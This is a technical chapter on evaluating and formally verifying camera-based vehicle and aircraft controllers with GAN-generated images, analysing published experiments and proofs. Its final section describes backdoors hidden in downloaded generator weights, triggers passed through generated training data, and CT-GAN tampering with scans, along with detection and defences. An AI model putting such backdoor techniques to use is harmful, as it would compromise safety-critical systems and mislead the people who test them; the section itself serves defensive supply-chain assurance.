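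A weaker form of dependence is common in research. Maryam and colleagues trained each generator on the tested classifier's training set to make the comparison fair, and in DESIGNATE the generator and the network both learned from Cityscapes. DESIGNATE's simulator adds new arrangements of cars and buildings, but the appearance of every surface comes from data the network was trained on. If that data contains no wet cobblestones, the tests won't either. Such tests are acceptable for finding faults, but they are weak evidence that there are none, because the generator's training data has the same gaps as the network's.

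For the driverless shuttle, a team with 40 recorded journeys might use 20 to train the detector, 8 to train the test generator and 12 as reserved real data. This split leaves fewer journeys for each purpose. If there are too few, the generator can share the detector's training journeys, with the drawback just described, but neither should be trained on the 12 reserved journeys.

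## A worked case: night-driving images made from day images

Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021), in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, used generated night images both to train a detector and to test one. They worked with highway recordings from Volkswagen's innovation centre in California. Their generator and detector are now old, but researchers still use the design of their training experiment. For example, *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) translates one set of day images with several diffusion models, trains detectors on the translated images, and scores them on real night images.

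### The data and the generator

Xu and colleagues recorded about eight hours of driving and labelled the cars, motorbikes and big vehicles (trucks and buses) in 3,959 images, only 299 of which were taken at night. Fog, rain and accidents were too rare to analyse, so the team treated night as the missing condition. They used 3,511 day images and up to 150 night images for training, and kept 149 of each for testing.

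The generator was a CycleGAN pretrained on day and night images from two public collections. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,800 pairs of unlabelled day and night images from their own camera. The images in a pair did not have to show matching scenes. They chose the final version by eye and do not report how many vehicles it removed from or added to the images.

Their main experiment assumes that the team has no labelled night data, but the generator had learned from at least 1,800 real night images taken by the same camera. The results therefore apply to a team with plenty of unlabelled night recordings, and not to one that has never recorded the condition it wants to generate.

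### Training: better detection on real night images

The detector was YOLOv5, and its score was mAP, the mean over the three classes of each class's average precision (AP). *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives the usual definition:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here $R_n$ is the share of real objects found at the $n$-th alarm threshold, and $P_n$ is the share of detections that are correct. Xu and colleagues trained five detectors for each setting and averaged their scores.

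| Added to 3,511 real day images | mAP on real night images |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.205 |
| 150 generated night images | 0.343 |
| 150 real night images | 0.379 |
| 3,511 generated night images | 0.445 |

The first 150 generated images enlarged the training set by only 4% but produced more than half of the improvement, so extra weight updates cannot explain most of the gain. The experiment did not compare the generated images with day images darkened by ordinary software, so we cannot tell how much of the gain required a GAN.

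The gap between 150 real and 150 generated images is 0.036, about the same as the standard deviation across the five detectors. The comparison may also understate the value of real images. According to the supplement by Xu and colleagues, the 150 night training images contained 6.8 cars each on average and no motorbikes, while the night test images contained 13.8 cars each and 12 motorbikes in all. A random split would rarely produce such a difference. Real training images more like the test images might have helped more.

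Two refinements made little difference. Adding generated day images, so that the detector could not associate the generator's artefacts with night, raised the night score from 0.445 to 0.450. Giving vehicle pixels ten times the weight of background pixels in CycleGAN's cycle loss raised it to 0.455. Both gains are well within the usual variation between training runs.

Later experiments on BDD, the public driving dataset, give conflicting results on whether CycleGAN helps. Lida Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also used YOLOv5, and generated images raised its mAP at night from 31.8% to 37.9% without labelled night images. Replacing 5,000 of the 40,000 day images with real night images gave a higher mAP of 41.9%. Once half of the training images were real night images, the generated ones added only 0.2 points.

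Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, used a different detector and a stricter form of mAP, and found that CycleGAN's images lowered the score from 13.75% to 13.16%. The score for traffic lights fell from 8.28% to 4.60%. They explain that a discriminator can associate lights with night, which encourages the generator to add false headlights and signals. Their own translator penalises such additions, and its images raised the overall score to 17.40%, close to the 17.86% of a detector trained on real night images. The Volkswagen study had no traffic-light class, so its scores could not have revealed this fault directly.

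### Training on cut-ins that nobody had recorded

Xu and colleagues also tried to detect sharp cut-ins, in which another vehicle abruptly changes lane into the space ahead. Their recordings contained only 11 cut-ins, and they kept all of them for testing, along with 11 clips of normal driving.

To make training clips, the researchers moved a virtual vehicle through a game engine and overlaid its outline on the label maps of real video. The generator pix2pixHD then turned the edited maps into frames. A classifier trained on these clips found 66% of the real cut-ins, and 88% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers instead pasted only the generated vehicle into real frames, the classifier found 35%. They suspect it had learned to detect colour changes around the pasted vehicle instead of the vehicle's motion.

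Out of 11 events, 66% is about seven and 35% is about four. The 95% confidence interval for a detection rate of seven out of 11 is 31% to 89%, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but gives only a very rough estimate of how well.

The training set also allowed a shortcut. It contained 94 real clips, all of normal driving, and 207 generated clips, of which 97 showed cut-ins. A classifier could therefore learn to treat any real-looking clip as normal, and one that did would miss cut-ins in the real test clips. The 110 generated clips of normal driving weaken this cue but do not remove it. Retraining without the 94 real clips would show whether the classifier then finds more of the 11 events.

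### Testing: class errors that cancel

For the test experiment, Xu and colleagues took the detectors trained only on real day images and ran them on the 149 real night images and on night versions of the 149 day test images.

| Class | Objects in real night images | Objects in generated night images | AP, real | AP, generated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 | 0.392 | +0.203 |
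| Big vehicles | 227 | 180 | 0.132 | 0.051 | −0.081 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 21 | 0.294 | 0.119 | −0.175 |
| Overall (mAP) | 2,294 | 1,197 | 0.205 | 0.188 | −0.017 |

The overall scores look close, but only because a large error in one direction offsets two in the other:

$$\frac{0.203 - 0.081 - 0.175}{3} \approx -0.018$$

This matches the reported difference apart from rounding. The average absolute class error is 0.153, nine times as large. The detector appeared twice as good at finding cars on the generated images as on the real ones, which could create false confidence. The generated test underestimated the detector's performance on big vehicles and motorbikes.

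The agreement also depends on giving every class equal weight. If each class counted in proportion to its number of objects in the real night images, the overall scores would be 0.18 on real images and 0.36 on generated ones. Under equal weights, 12 motorbikes count as much as 2,055 cars. Finding one more motorbike, with no false detections ranked above it, would add about 1/12 to the motorbike score and 0.028 to the overall score, which is more than the difference between the two tests.

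### Different scenes as well as different images

It would be wrong to blame the generator for all of these class errors, because the two test sets show different roads and traffic. Average precision also depends on how many objects there are to find. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, write precision as

$$P = \frac{R\,N}{R\,N + F}$$

where $R$ is the share of objects found, $N$ the number of objects and $F$ the number of false detections. Suppose a detector finds 40% of the cars in each test set and makes 300 false detections. Its precision is 73% with 2,055 cars and 57% with 996, although it is equally good at finding cars in both.

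Judging by the counts, the detector should have done better on the real images for cars and on the generated images for motorbikes. The opposite happened in both cases, and for cars it scored less than half as well on the real images, so something else must have outweighed the counts. The real night images had twice as many cars each, so more of the cars may have been distant or partly hidden. Or the generator may have left cars easier to see than they are on a real night. Xu and colleagues attribute the class differences to the mix of objects, which is plausible, but a fault in the generator would fit the same figures.

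Hoiem and colleagues replace $N$ with the same constant for every set, which removes the effect of the counts. This would be an easy improvement to the original analysis, but it does not make the objects equally difficult to detect. Hoiem and colleagues also found that object size was the best single predictor of detection performance, so the comparison would at least have to separate objects by size.

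*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether generated images rank models correctly, by scoring 40 segmentation networks on generated and real night scenes. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83 when a GAN generated the images and 0.85 when a diffusion model did, more than twice the correlation between scores on ordinary day images and real night images. This is good evidence for using generated images to choose between networks. It does not show how well any network performs at night, because a test that scored every network 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1 with the real scores. For single classes, the diffusion images gave a correlation of 0.71 for cars but only 0.39 for motorcycles and 0.32 for buses.

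### The same test with matched scenes

A better test would photograph each scene by day and at night, translate the day image, and run the detector on all three images. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *DarkDriving* that this is feasible. On a closed test field, their car automatically followed the same paths past parked vehicles by day and by night. Software paired images taken within 5 cm of each other, and people removed pairs in which moving objects differed, leaving 9,538 pairs.

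These pairs would suit a first test on cars, but they don't cover the whole Volkswagen problem. Wang and colleagues labelled only cars, and they drove at about 9 miles per hour to avoid motion blur, which a highway camera at night may well record. A team would have to add trucks and motorbikes, and repeat some scenes with moving traffic at higher speeds. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) show how such scenes could be staged in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*. They built a scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain.

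Neither the generator nor the detector should have been trained on images from the test location. Reviewers draw the bounding boxes on the day image and copy them to the real and generated night images, so all three have the same labelled objects. A vehicle that is too dark to see in the real night image should still be counted, because a generator that leaves it visible makes the test too easy.

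Using the same detector threshold as in the vehicle, the team then counts how often the detector finds an object in only one of the two night images, for each class and distance. Comparing these results with those on the day image shows how much of the effect of darkness the generator reproduces. If the detector finds 95% of trucks by day, 60% in the real night images and 80% in the generated ones, the generator has reproduced only 15 of the 35 percentage points lost.

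Some disagreement would occur even with a perfect generator, because headlights and sensor noise vary between drives. The team can measure this with a second real night drive. If the detector's results differ for 6% of cars between the two real drives, an 8% disagreement with the generated images is a small problem. The team should also vary the lighting, as Wang and colleagues did with street lamps and headlights, because CycleGAN produces only one night image from each day image and may match a lit road well but an unlit one badly.

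Matching also reduces the number of objects needed. Suppose the detector misses 30% of motorbikes in both kinds of night image, and its results differ for 10% of the matched motorbikes. Estimating the difference in miss rates to within five points at 95% confidence then takes

$$n \approx 0.10 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 154$$

motorbikes. With different motorbikes in the two sets, the factor 0.10 becomes $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, and the test needs about 645 in each set. The original study had 12 and 21.

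These figures assume independent sightings, but repeated images of one parked motorbike are not independent. The 9,538 image pairs in DarkDriving come from only 23 pairs of drives. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge: A Retrospective* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2015) used random resampling, known as bootstrapping, to judge whether two algorithms differed significantly. The team should resample whole drives instead of single images.

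### What an assessor could accept

The training result is the strongest part of the original study because the scores come from real night images. With 3,511 generated images added, AP rose from 0.189 to 0.431 for cars and from 0.132 to 0.468 for big vehicles. Both increases are far larger than the variation between runs. An assessor could accept that the generated images improved this detector for this camera on these highways. The motorbike result is based on too few objects to support a separate claim.

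Before accepting even that much, the assessor should ask how Xu and colleagues divided the data. They sampled the labelled images at random from eight hours of video, about one every seven seconds, so the same truck could appear in both training and test images. They also used a held-out validation set to choose the best version of each detector, but the training and test images already account for all 3,959 labelled images. If the validation images came from the test set, the scores are too high.

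The improvement does not show that the detector is safe at night. Its mAP at night was still 0.445, compared with 0.643 by day, and neither figure gives the share of vehicles it would miss at the threshold used in a car.

**This evidence doesn't justify replacing real test images with generated ones.** Xu and colleagues call their results on this question inconclusive, but one of their examples shows how generated images can help find faults. In a generated night image, the day-only detector mistook the lower half of a truck for a car, perhaps because headlights illuminate only that part. It made the same mistake in a real night image, so an assessor can accept the fault as genuine. The assessor should then ask the team to measure how often it occurs on real trucks at night.

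## Proving safety with a GAN in place of the camera

Even a carefully matched test checks only the images in its test set. A formal proof is meant to show that a vehicle stays safe from every starting point in a stated range, whatever its camera records along the way. When a GAN replaces the camera, the proof has to cover every image that the generator can produce.

### Replacing pixels with a few inputs

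A verifier for neural networks takes a bounded region of inputs and calculates limits on the output that hold everywhere in that region. If the limits are too loose to show whether the network is safe, it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. This works for networks with a few inputs but not for images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied an aircraft controller whose images have only 8 × 16 pixels, but splitting each pixel's brightness range in half would still create $2^{128}$ regions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

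The other difficulty is that there is no mathematical description of how a runway looks from each position, and faster computers would not provide one. Verification researchers have therefore mostly proved a weaker property, that the output changes little if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Real changes to an image are rarely this limited. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and that pixel limits wide enough to allow for this would be too loose to prove anything.

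A camera surrogate gets around both difficulties. Joining its generator $G$ to the controller $C$ gives a single network that turns the vehicle's state $s$ and a few random numbers $z$, called latent variables, into an action $u$:

$$u = C(G(s,z))$$

The image is now only an intermediate layer in the joined network. For the taxiing aircraft, this network has four inputs (two state variables and two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels, and an engineer can specify a range for each of the four.

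### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied this to a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. The state consists of the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. A neural network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule converts the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ into a steering angle $\varphi$. With distances in metres and angles in degrees, the rule is

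$$\varphi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

The training data were 10,000 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, taken along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, at positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30° off the runway's direction. The images were cropped and reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the controller's input size. The latent variables were meant to capture what the state leaves out, chiefly how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines whether the camera sees a dash of the centreline or a gap.

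Most verifiers cannot handle the convolutional networks that make good GANs. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional GAN first, then trained a smaller, plain network with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce the GAN generator's image for each state and latent vector.

The analysis divides the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell can produce with any permitted latent values. The equations of motion then give a rectangle that contains every possible next state, and the analysis treats each cell that the rectangle touches as reachable.

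Suppose a cell covers positions from 3.00 to 3.17 metres and headings from 0° to 0.47°, and the steering angle lies between −2.8° and −2.0° for all the generated images. The aircraft's front and rear wheels are 5 metres apart, so at 5 m/s its heading changes each second by about the steering angle. One second later, its heading lies between −2.8° and −1.5° and its position between about 2.88 and 3.12 metres. That rectangle can touch up to 12 cells, and the next step of the analysis starts from the whole of each one. This outward rounding can add states but cannot remove any. Any cell the analysis proves safe is therefore safe for this generator, though the analysis may fail to prove this for some safe cells.

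The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline. To find out whether the aircraft could cross them, Katz and colleagues marked all cells beyond the edges, then repeatedly marked any cell that could lead to a marked one, until they found no more. At every position on the runway, the cells with a reasonably small heading error remained unmarked. The researchers also calculated forwards from every position on the runway with heading errors of up to 10°. The set of reachable cells shrank until it stopped changing after 16 seconds, when it covered only states near the centreline.

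The 16-second figure depends on the analysis as well as on the aircraft. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the calculation in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The set settled after 22 seconds with the original method and after 26 seconds with a more precise one. It settled later with the more precise method because it kept shrinking, to 240 cells instead of 661.

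The proof also assumes that the controller updates the steering once a second. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found that a comparable method could prove 90% of the state space safe at one update a second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. More frequent steering normally improves control, so the decline reflects rounding errors that build up with every step. They also developed a method for continuous steering that covered 84%. This result is not yet a complete proof, because the method replaces the controller with simpler local models, and for about 80% of the cells existing tools could not determine whether these models were accurate enough.

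### Nearest-image recall

To estimate how many real images the generator cannot produce, and the proof therefore does not cover, Katz and colleagues took each training image $o_i$, with its known state $s_i$, and had the verifier search the permitted latent values $\mathcal{Z}$ for the closest image that the generator could produce:

$$d_i = \min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \|o_i - G(s_i, z)\|_2, \qquad \text{recall}(r) = \text{share of images with } d_i \le r$$

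The verifier searches every image the generator can produce, so this measure, unlike the recall measure based on neighbours in feature space, does not depend on which images are sampled.

Katz and colleagues also tried training the small network as a GAN against the original discriminator. The resulting generator collapsed and appeared to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline. The metric detected the collapse, since this generator's distances to the training images were clearly larger than those of the distilled generator. They therefore used the distilled generator for the proof.

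This recall has two weaknesses as evidence about a real camera. It was measured on the images used to train the GAN, so it cannot show how well the generator covers new ones. It is also based on pixel distance, which does not determine how the controller reacts: a distance of 1 could mean that one pixel turned from white to black, or that all 128 pixels changed by about 9% of the brightness range. A team could add a check on held-out images that compares the controller's response to each real image with its response to the nearest generated one.

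### Less variety makes the proof easier

Nothing in the proof itself penalises a poor generator. If a team narrows the latent range from $\mathcal{Z}$ to a smaller range $\mathcal{Z}'$, the generator can produce fewer images for each state, so the steering limits become tighter or stay the same, and so does the set of reachable states:

$$\mathcal{Z}' \subseteq \mathcal{Z} \;\Rightarrow\; G(s,\mathcal{Z}') \subseteq G(s,\mathcal{Z}) \;\Rightarrow\; C(G(s,\mathcal{Z}')) \subseteq C(G(s,\mathcal{Z}))$$

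Every cell that is safe with the wide range is also safe with the narrow one, but not the other way round. Mode collapse has a similar effect. If the controller swerves whenever a dash comes into view, but the generator produces only the gaps between dashes, one can prove that the aircraft never swerves. An assessor who compared generators by the share of cells proved safe could choose the collapsed one.

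Katz and colleagues trained the generator with both latent variables between −1 and 1, but verified only values between −0.8 and 0.8 because images near the ends of the training range often contained artefacts. This excludes 36% of the combinations used in training. Their reason was sound, and recall did not fall significantly, but the proof does not cover any real view that only the excluded values could produce. The safety case should state the verified range and report recall within it.

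The analysis lets the latent variables take any permitted values at each step, as if the light could change completely from one image to the next. This makes it stricter than reality, so it may fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but the added strictness cannot cause a false proof of safety.

The training images also limit the proof, because they came from the X-Plane simulator and showed only one part of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Even perfect recall would mean only that the generator covers what X-Plane shows of that part of the runway. A claim about the real aircraft would also need evidence that X-Plane's images, once reduced to 128 pixels, match those from the wing camera.

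### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The car's state consists of its distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 m/s. They divided the range of possible states into 10,000 cells. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the controller updates the brakes 20 times a second.

The usual method, which rounds outwards to whole cells after every step, could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. In one step of a twentieth of a second, such a car moves at most 1.5 cm and slows by at least 0.13 m/s, so it stops within three steps. But a cell is 60 cm wide and covers speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s. Once the car crosses even slightly into the next cell, the analysis must include every position and speed in that cell. After a hundred such steps, the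 positions it includes extend to the obstacle, although the car should have stopped long before.

Their remedy was to join two or three steps into one large network, with a copy of the generator and controller for each, and to round only at the end. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, then resolved all the cells that remained open, using the same GAN:

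| Analysis of the braking system with the greyscale GAN | Cells proved safe | Cells found unsafe | Cells open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, two steps joined | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps joined | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

Akinwande and colleagues first searched each cell for a collision by simulation, then split the remaining cells into smaller pieces where necessary. In their most productive step, which settled 3,774 cells, they calculated forwards from a cell to an intermediate time and backwards from a collision, and showed that the two sets of states did not meet. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors. They do not claim that it rules out rounding errors in the verification software's arithmetic, which a safety case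 would also have to address.

Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells, 38% of the total, unresolved, and all but one turned out to be safe. These cells were therefore unresolved because of a weakness in the earlier analysis, not in the controller. Roughly 3,300 of the 3,464 unsafe cells contain states from which no controller could stop in time, because even at full braking the modelled car slows by only 7.9 m/s each second and needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s.

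Cai and colleagues also found that a slower controller can be easier to verify. When they cut its updates from 20 to 5 a second, the share of open cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%. A team that chose its update rate to maximise the share of cells proved safe could therefore end up with a slightly less safe car.

### What the complete result covers

The analysis of the greyscale system is complete, but only for a very narrow set of images. Cai and colleagues trained their generator with four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, then verified only values between −0.01 and 0.01, the same range that Akinwande and colleagues used. All four variables fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws. The latent variables are supposed to represent differences in weather, lighting and the look of the car ahead, but the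 result probably covers little more than one image for each distance.

Those images also match the simulator's poorly. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with 2,487 frames from the CARLA driving simulator, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The greyscale GAN scored 0.449, and a colour GAN from the same benchmark 0.489. Their replacement models scored 0.713 and 0.823 with far fewer parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the replacements, because they were trained on frames from the same set of simulated drives and the colour model also received the height of the sun in each frame. On the runway, a much simpler scene, the distilled GAN scored 0.849 and the best replacement 0.904.

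Each replacement is a decoder trained by direct comparison with simulator images, without a discriminator, so it is not a GAN. In the colour model, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. This is an important improvement for a safety case because a reader can tell what the verified range means and that it leaves out rain. With this model, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe. Another 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them yet. They had to replace the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, which is easier to verify.

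Even with better images and meaningful latent variables, the proof does not extend to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models on simulated frames, and they write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### Assuming a maximum distance from real images

One way to make that connection is to state how far the generator can be from the camera and include the difference in the proof. Let $h(s,\omega)$ be the real image in state $s$, where $\omega$ stands for everything else that affects it, such as light and weather. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that

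$$\sup_{s,\omega}\; \inf_{z}\; \|h(s,\omega) - G(s,z)\| \le \epsilon$$

This means that every real image lies within $\epsilon$ of some image that the generator can produce for the same state. At each step, the verifier calculates every next state that could result from any image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. The real image is among these, so the real next state is among the calculated states, and the same reasoning applies to the following step. If none of the calculated states is unsafe, the real vehicle is safe too.

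To save computing time, Ma and colleagues verify a random sample of starting states instead of all of them. If $V$ of $N$ sampled states pass, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

They used 2,000 states, which makes the subtracted term 0.03 at 95% confidence. Even if all the states pass, the formula guarantees safety for only 97% of starting states. An exact calculation for the case with no failures would raise this to about 99.85%. Both figures depend on the assumption about $\epsilon$.

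Ma and colleagues report no measured value of $\epsilon$. They did, however, use 400 real photographs with hand-labelled positions to adapt a generator trained on CARLA for a one-tenth-scale car in a model city.

The braking benchmark gives an idea of how large $\epsilon$ might be. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the greyscale GAN's root mean square error against simulator frames was 0.186 with the latent variables at zero, and the verified range keeps them very close to zero. At least one pixel in at least one frame must therefore be wrong by about that much, so a limit on every pixel's error would have to be at least about 0.19. If the verifier can change every pixel by almost a fifth of the full range, it could probably make the car ahead fade into the road, and the proof would fail. The assumption is useful only with a much more accurate generator or a controller that tolerates large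 changes.

To estimate $\epsilon$, a team would need real images that the generator has not learned from, each with an accurately surveyed vehicle position. It could then search for the generated image nearest to each one, as Katz and colleagues did. No finite sample can establish a limit for every possible image. If the largest distance among 3,000 independent images is $\epsilon$, then at 95% confidence up to 0.1% of future images could exceed it. A braking run in the benchmark lasts up to 238 frames, so the chance that at least one frame exceeds the limit could be as high as 24%. It would be better to treat each complete drive as one sample and record its largest distance, but the team would then need 3,000 drives to get the same 0.1% bound for future drives.

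### Measuring how far real and modelled drives diverge

Another approach accepts that the surrogate is inaccurate and measures the consequences. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables, so their model produces only one image for each state. They also train the model so that the controller responds to the generated image as it would to the real one. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. Geng and colleagues address this with a statistical margin that accounts for everything the model misses.

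They obtain the margin by conformal prediction, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The team records $k$ real runs and simulates each from the same start with the surrogate. For each pair, it notes the largest distance between the two paths and then sorts these distances. To cover a new run with probability $1-\alpha$, the margin is the distance at position

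$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 runs and 95% coverage, the margin is the 95th smallest distance. The team then enlarges the calculated set of states by this margin and checks whether the enlarged set is still acceptable.

Geng and colleagues tested this on three standard control tasks. Without the margin, they could certify 85% of the cells from which a controller balanced a pole on a moving cart, but with a 95% margin they could certify only 13%, because small errors grow quickly in that task. The share fell from 93% to 65% for a pendulum, and only from 96% to 94% for a car climbing a hill. A GAN surrogate would have needed a margin about 16 times as large for the pole. The "real" camera images in these tests were computer graphics. The software also enlarged only the final set of states, which is enough to show that a vehicle reaches a goal but not that it avoids a collision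 on the way. In a later version of the paper, Geng and colleagues claim results only for the surrogate and leave the transfer to a real system for future work.

For a road vehicle, the data would have to be complete real drives with the vehicle's position recorded throughout. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 drives, and 99.9% requires at least 999, because with fewer the formula points to an entry past the end of the list. The drives must also come from the same mix of starting points and conditions as later use, so drives on dry days would not support a claim about rain.

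### Bounding perception error without generating images

If the controller first estimates the vehicle's state, as in the taxiing and braking examples, a team can leave out the generator. Instead, the team runs the perception network on real images with known states, bounds the error of the estimates by conformal prediction, and has the verifier allow for any error within that bound. But one bound for all situations is usually too loose. Suppose a network misjudges distance by up to 0.2 metres when the car ahead is close and by up to 3 metres when it is far away. If the verifier has to allow for 3 metres everywhere, it cannot prove that the car stops one metre short of the car ahead.

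*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates separate bounds for different parts of the state space. On the hill-climbing task, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions that make the bounds as tight as possible.

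The team has to calculate each region's bound from separate data. With 100 regions, it needs at least 1,900 independent real images with known states for 95% coverage in each region, and 99,900 for 99.9% coverage. It also has to use different data to choose the regions and to calculate the bounds, or the bounds will be too optimistic. That is a lot of data, but validating a GAN surrogate would also require real images with known states. For a controller of this type, the team should therefore try bounding the perception error directly before it builds a generator.

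Explicit geometry can replace both the generator and the statistics when a scene is simple enough. Estornell and colleagues split an image into objects, describe how each one moves or rotates as the state changes, and calculate limits for every pixel. These limits are guaranteed to contain every image the geometric description allows, whereas a learned generator may miss some. They tested the method on simple simulated tasks such as the pole and the pendulum. To apply it to painted lines on a runway, a team would need surveyed markings and a calibrated camera instead of a large set of training images. The team would still have to show that shadows, worn paint and wet surfaces stay within the limits.

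## Protecting the generator and its data from tampering

A proof or test result applies only to the generator and data the team used. If someone alters the generator before the team downloads it, or changes its output afterwards, the safety case no longer describes the real system. A generator is therefore a supply-chain component, like a purchased sensor, and the team has to account for where it came from and how it was handled.

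### Hidden behaviour in a downloaded generator

Few teams train a large generator from scratch. Training StyleGAN took about 41 days on one graphics processor, so it is easier to download its weights, the numbers it learned. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, examined how a malicious supplier could hide a backdoor in downloaded weights. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only for inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoored generator turns ordinary random vectors into ordinary images, but turns one particular vector, the trigger, into an image the attacker chose. The researchers hid a picture of a stop sign in StyleGAN with less than a day of computing, and pixel values in its other outputs changed by just over 2% on average.

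Standard quality checks miss this tampering because they measure the generator's ordinary outputs. On handwritten digits, the original generator had an FID of 7.68 (lower is better), and the versions that Rawat and colleagues compromised by three different methods had FIDs of 6.98, 7.04 and 7.88.

Looking at more outputs did not help either. The researchers drew a million images from each compromised generator, and none resembled the hidden one. They explain why with an example in which the hidden image appears whenever all 128 coordinates of the random vector are positive. Each coordinate is positive half the time, so the probability per sample is

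$$2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

If a million random samples from a generator are all harmless, we can be 95% confident that random sampling produces harmful output less than about three times in a million. This limit does not apply to an attacker who can choose the generator's input.

Inspecting the generator itself worked better. Rawat and colleagues used optimisation to search for the input vector whose image came closest to a suspected target, and this recovered the hidden image from most of the small generators. The search failed on two GANs with added units, but an unusual pattern of zeros in their weights revealed the change. StyleGAN's weights looked normal, and the search seemed to be the only way to find the stop sign. The search also requires some idea of what the hidden image might be. No single inspection caught every case. A supplier who offers a generator only as an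 online service can hide a backdoor almost perfectly, so a team should insist on having the weights.

The danger depends on who controls the input. If a generator runs on the team's own computers, an attacker has to influence or predict its random numbers. A seed, the starting value of the random-number program, determines these numbers, so the team should choose its own seed rather than keep one from the supplier's sample code. Rawat and colleagues also consider it a warning sign if the supplier prescribes an unusual distribution of random inputs. They did not test generators that translate camera images, which are probably more exposed because anyone can place a pattern in front of a vehicle's camera.

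As an extra precaution, they recommend training the generator further on its own normal behaviour to remove any other behaviour. This changes the weights, so the team has to repeat its quality tests.

### Training images that carry a trigger

A backdoor can also pass from a generator to the network that trains on its images. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) altered diffusion models so that their images of one class contained a hidden pattern. The images looked normal and their labels were correct. A classifier trained on them assigned that class to other images containing the pattern. When the generator was trained from scratch on small photographs, the attack succeeded in about 60% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the pattern. When an existing model, Stable Diffusion, was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the attack succeeded in only 2.5% of cases, but a purpose-built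 training method made fine-tuning effective too.

This is a deliberate version of the shortcuts that generators can introduce by accident. Testing on independent real images normally shows whether flawed training images have harmed a detector, but here the real images do not contain the pattern, so the compromised network performs well on them. A pedestrian classifier could pass every such test and still label a person as background when a certain sticker is in view. More test images of the same kind would not reveal the fault, so the team has to rely on knowing where the generator and its training data came from.

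### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

An attacker can also use a GAN to alter a recording after the sensor has made it. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with lung cancer, using two conditional GANs trained to fill in a missing part of a CT scan. The GAN trained on cancerous tissue could add a tumour to a scan, and the GAN trained on healthy tissue could remove one, both automatically and within milliseconds.

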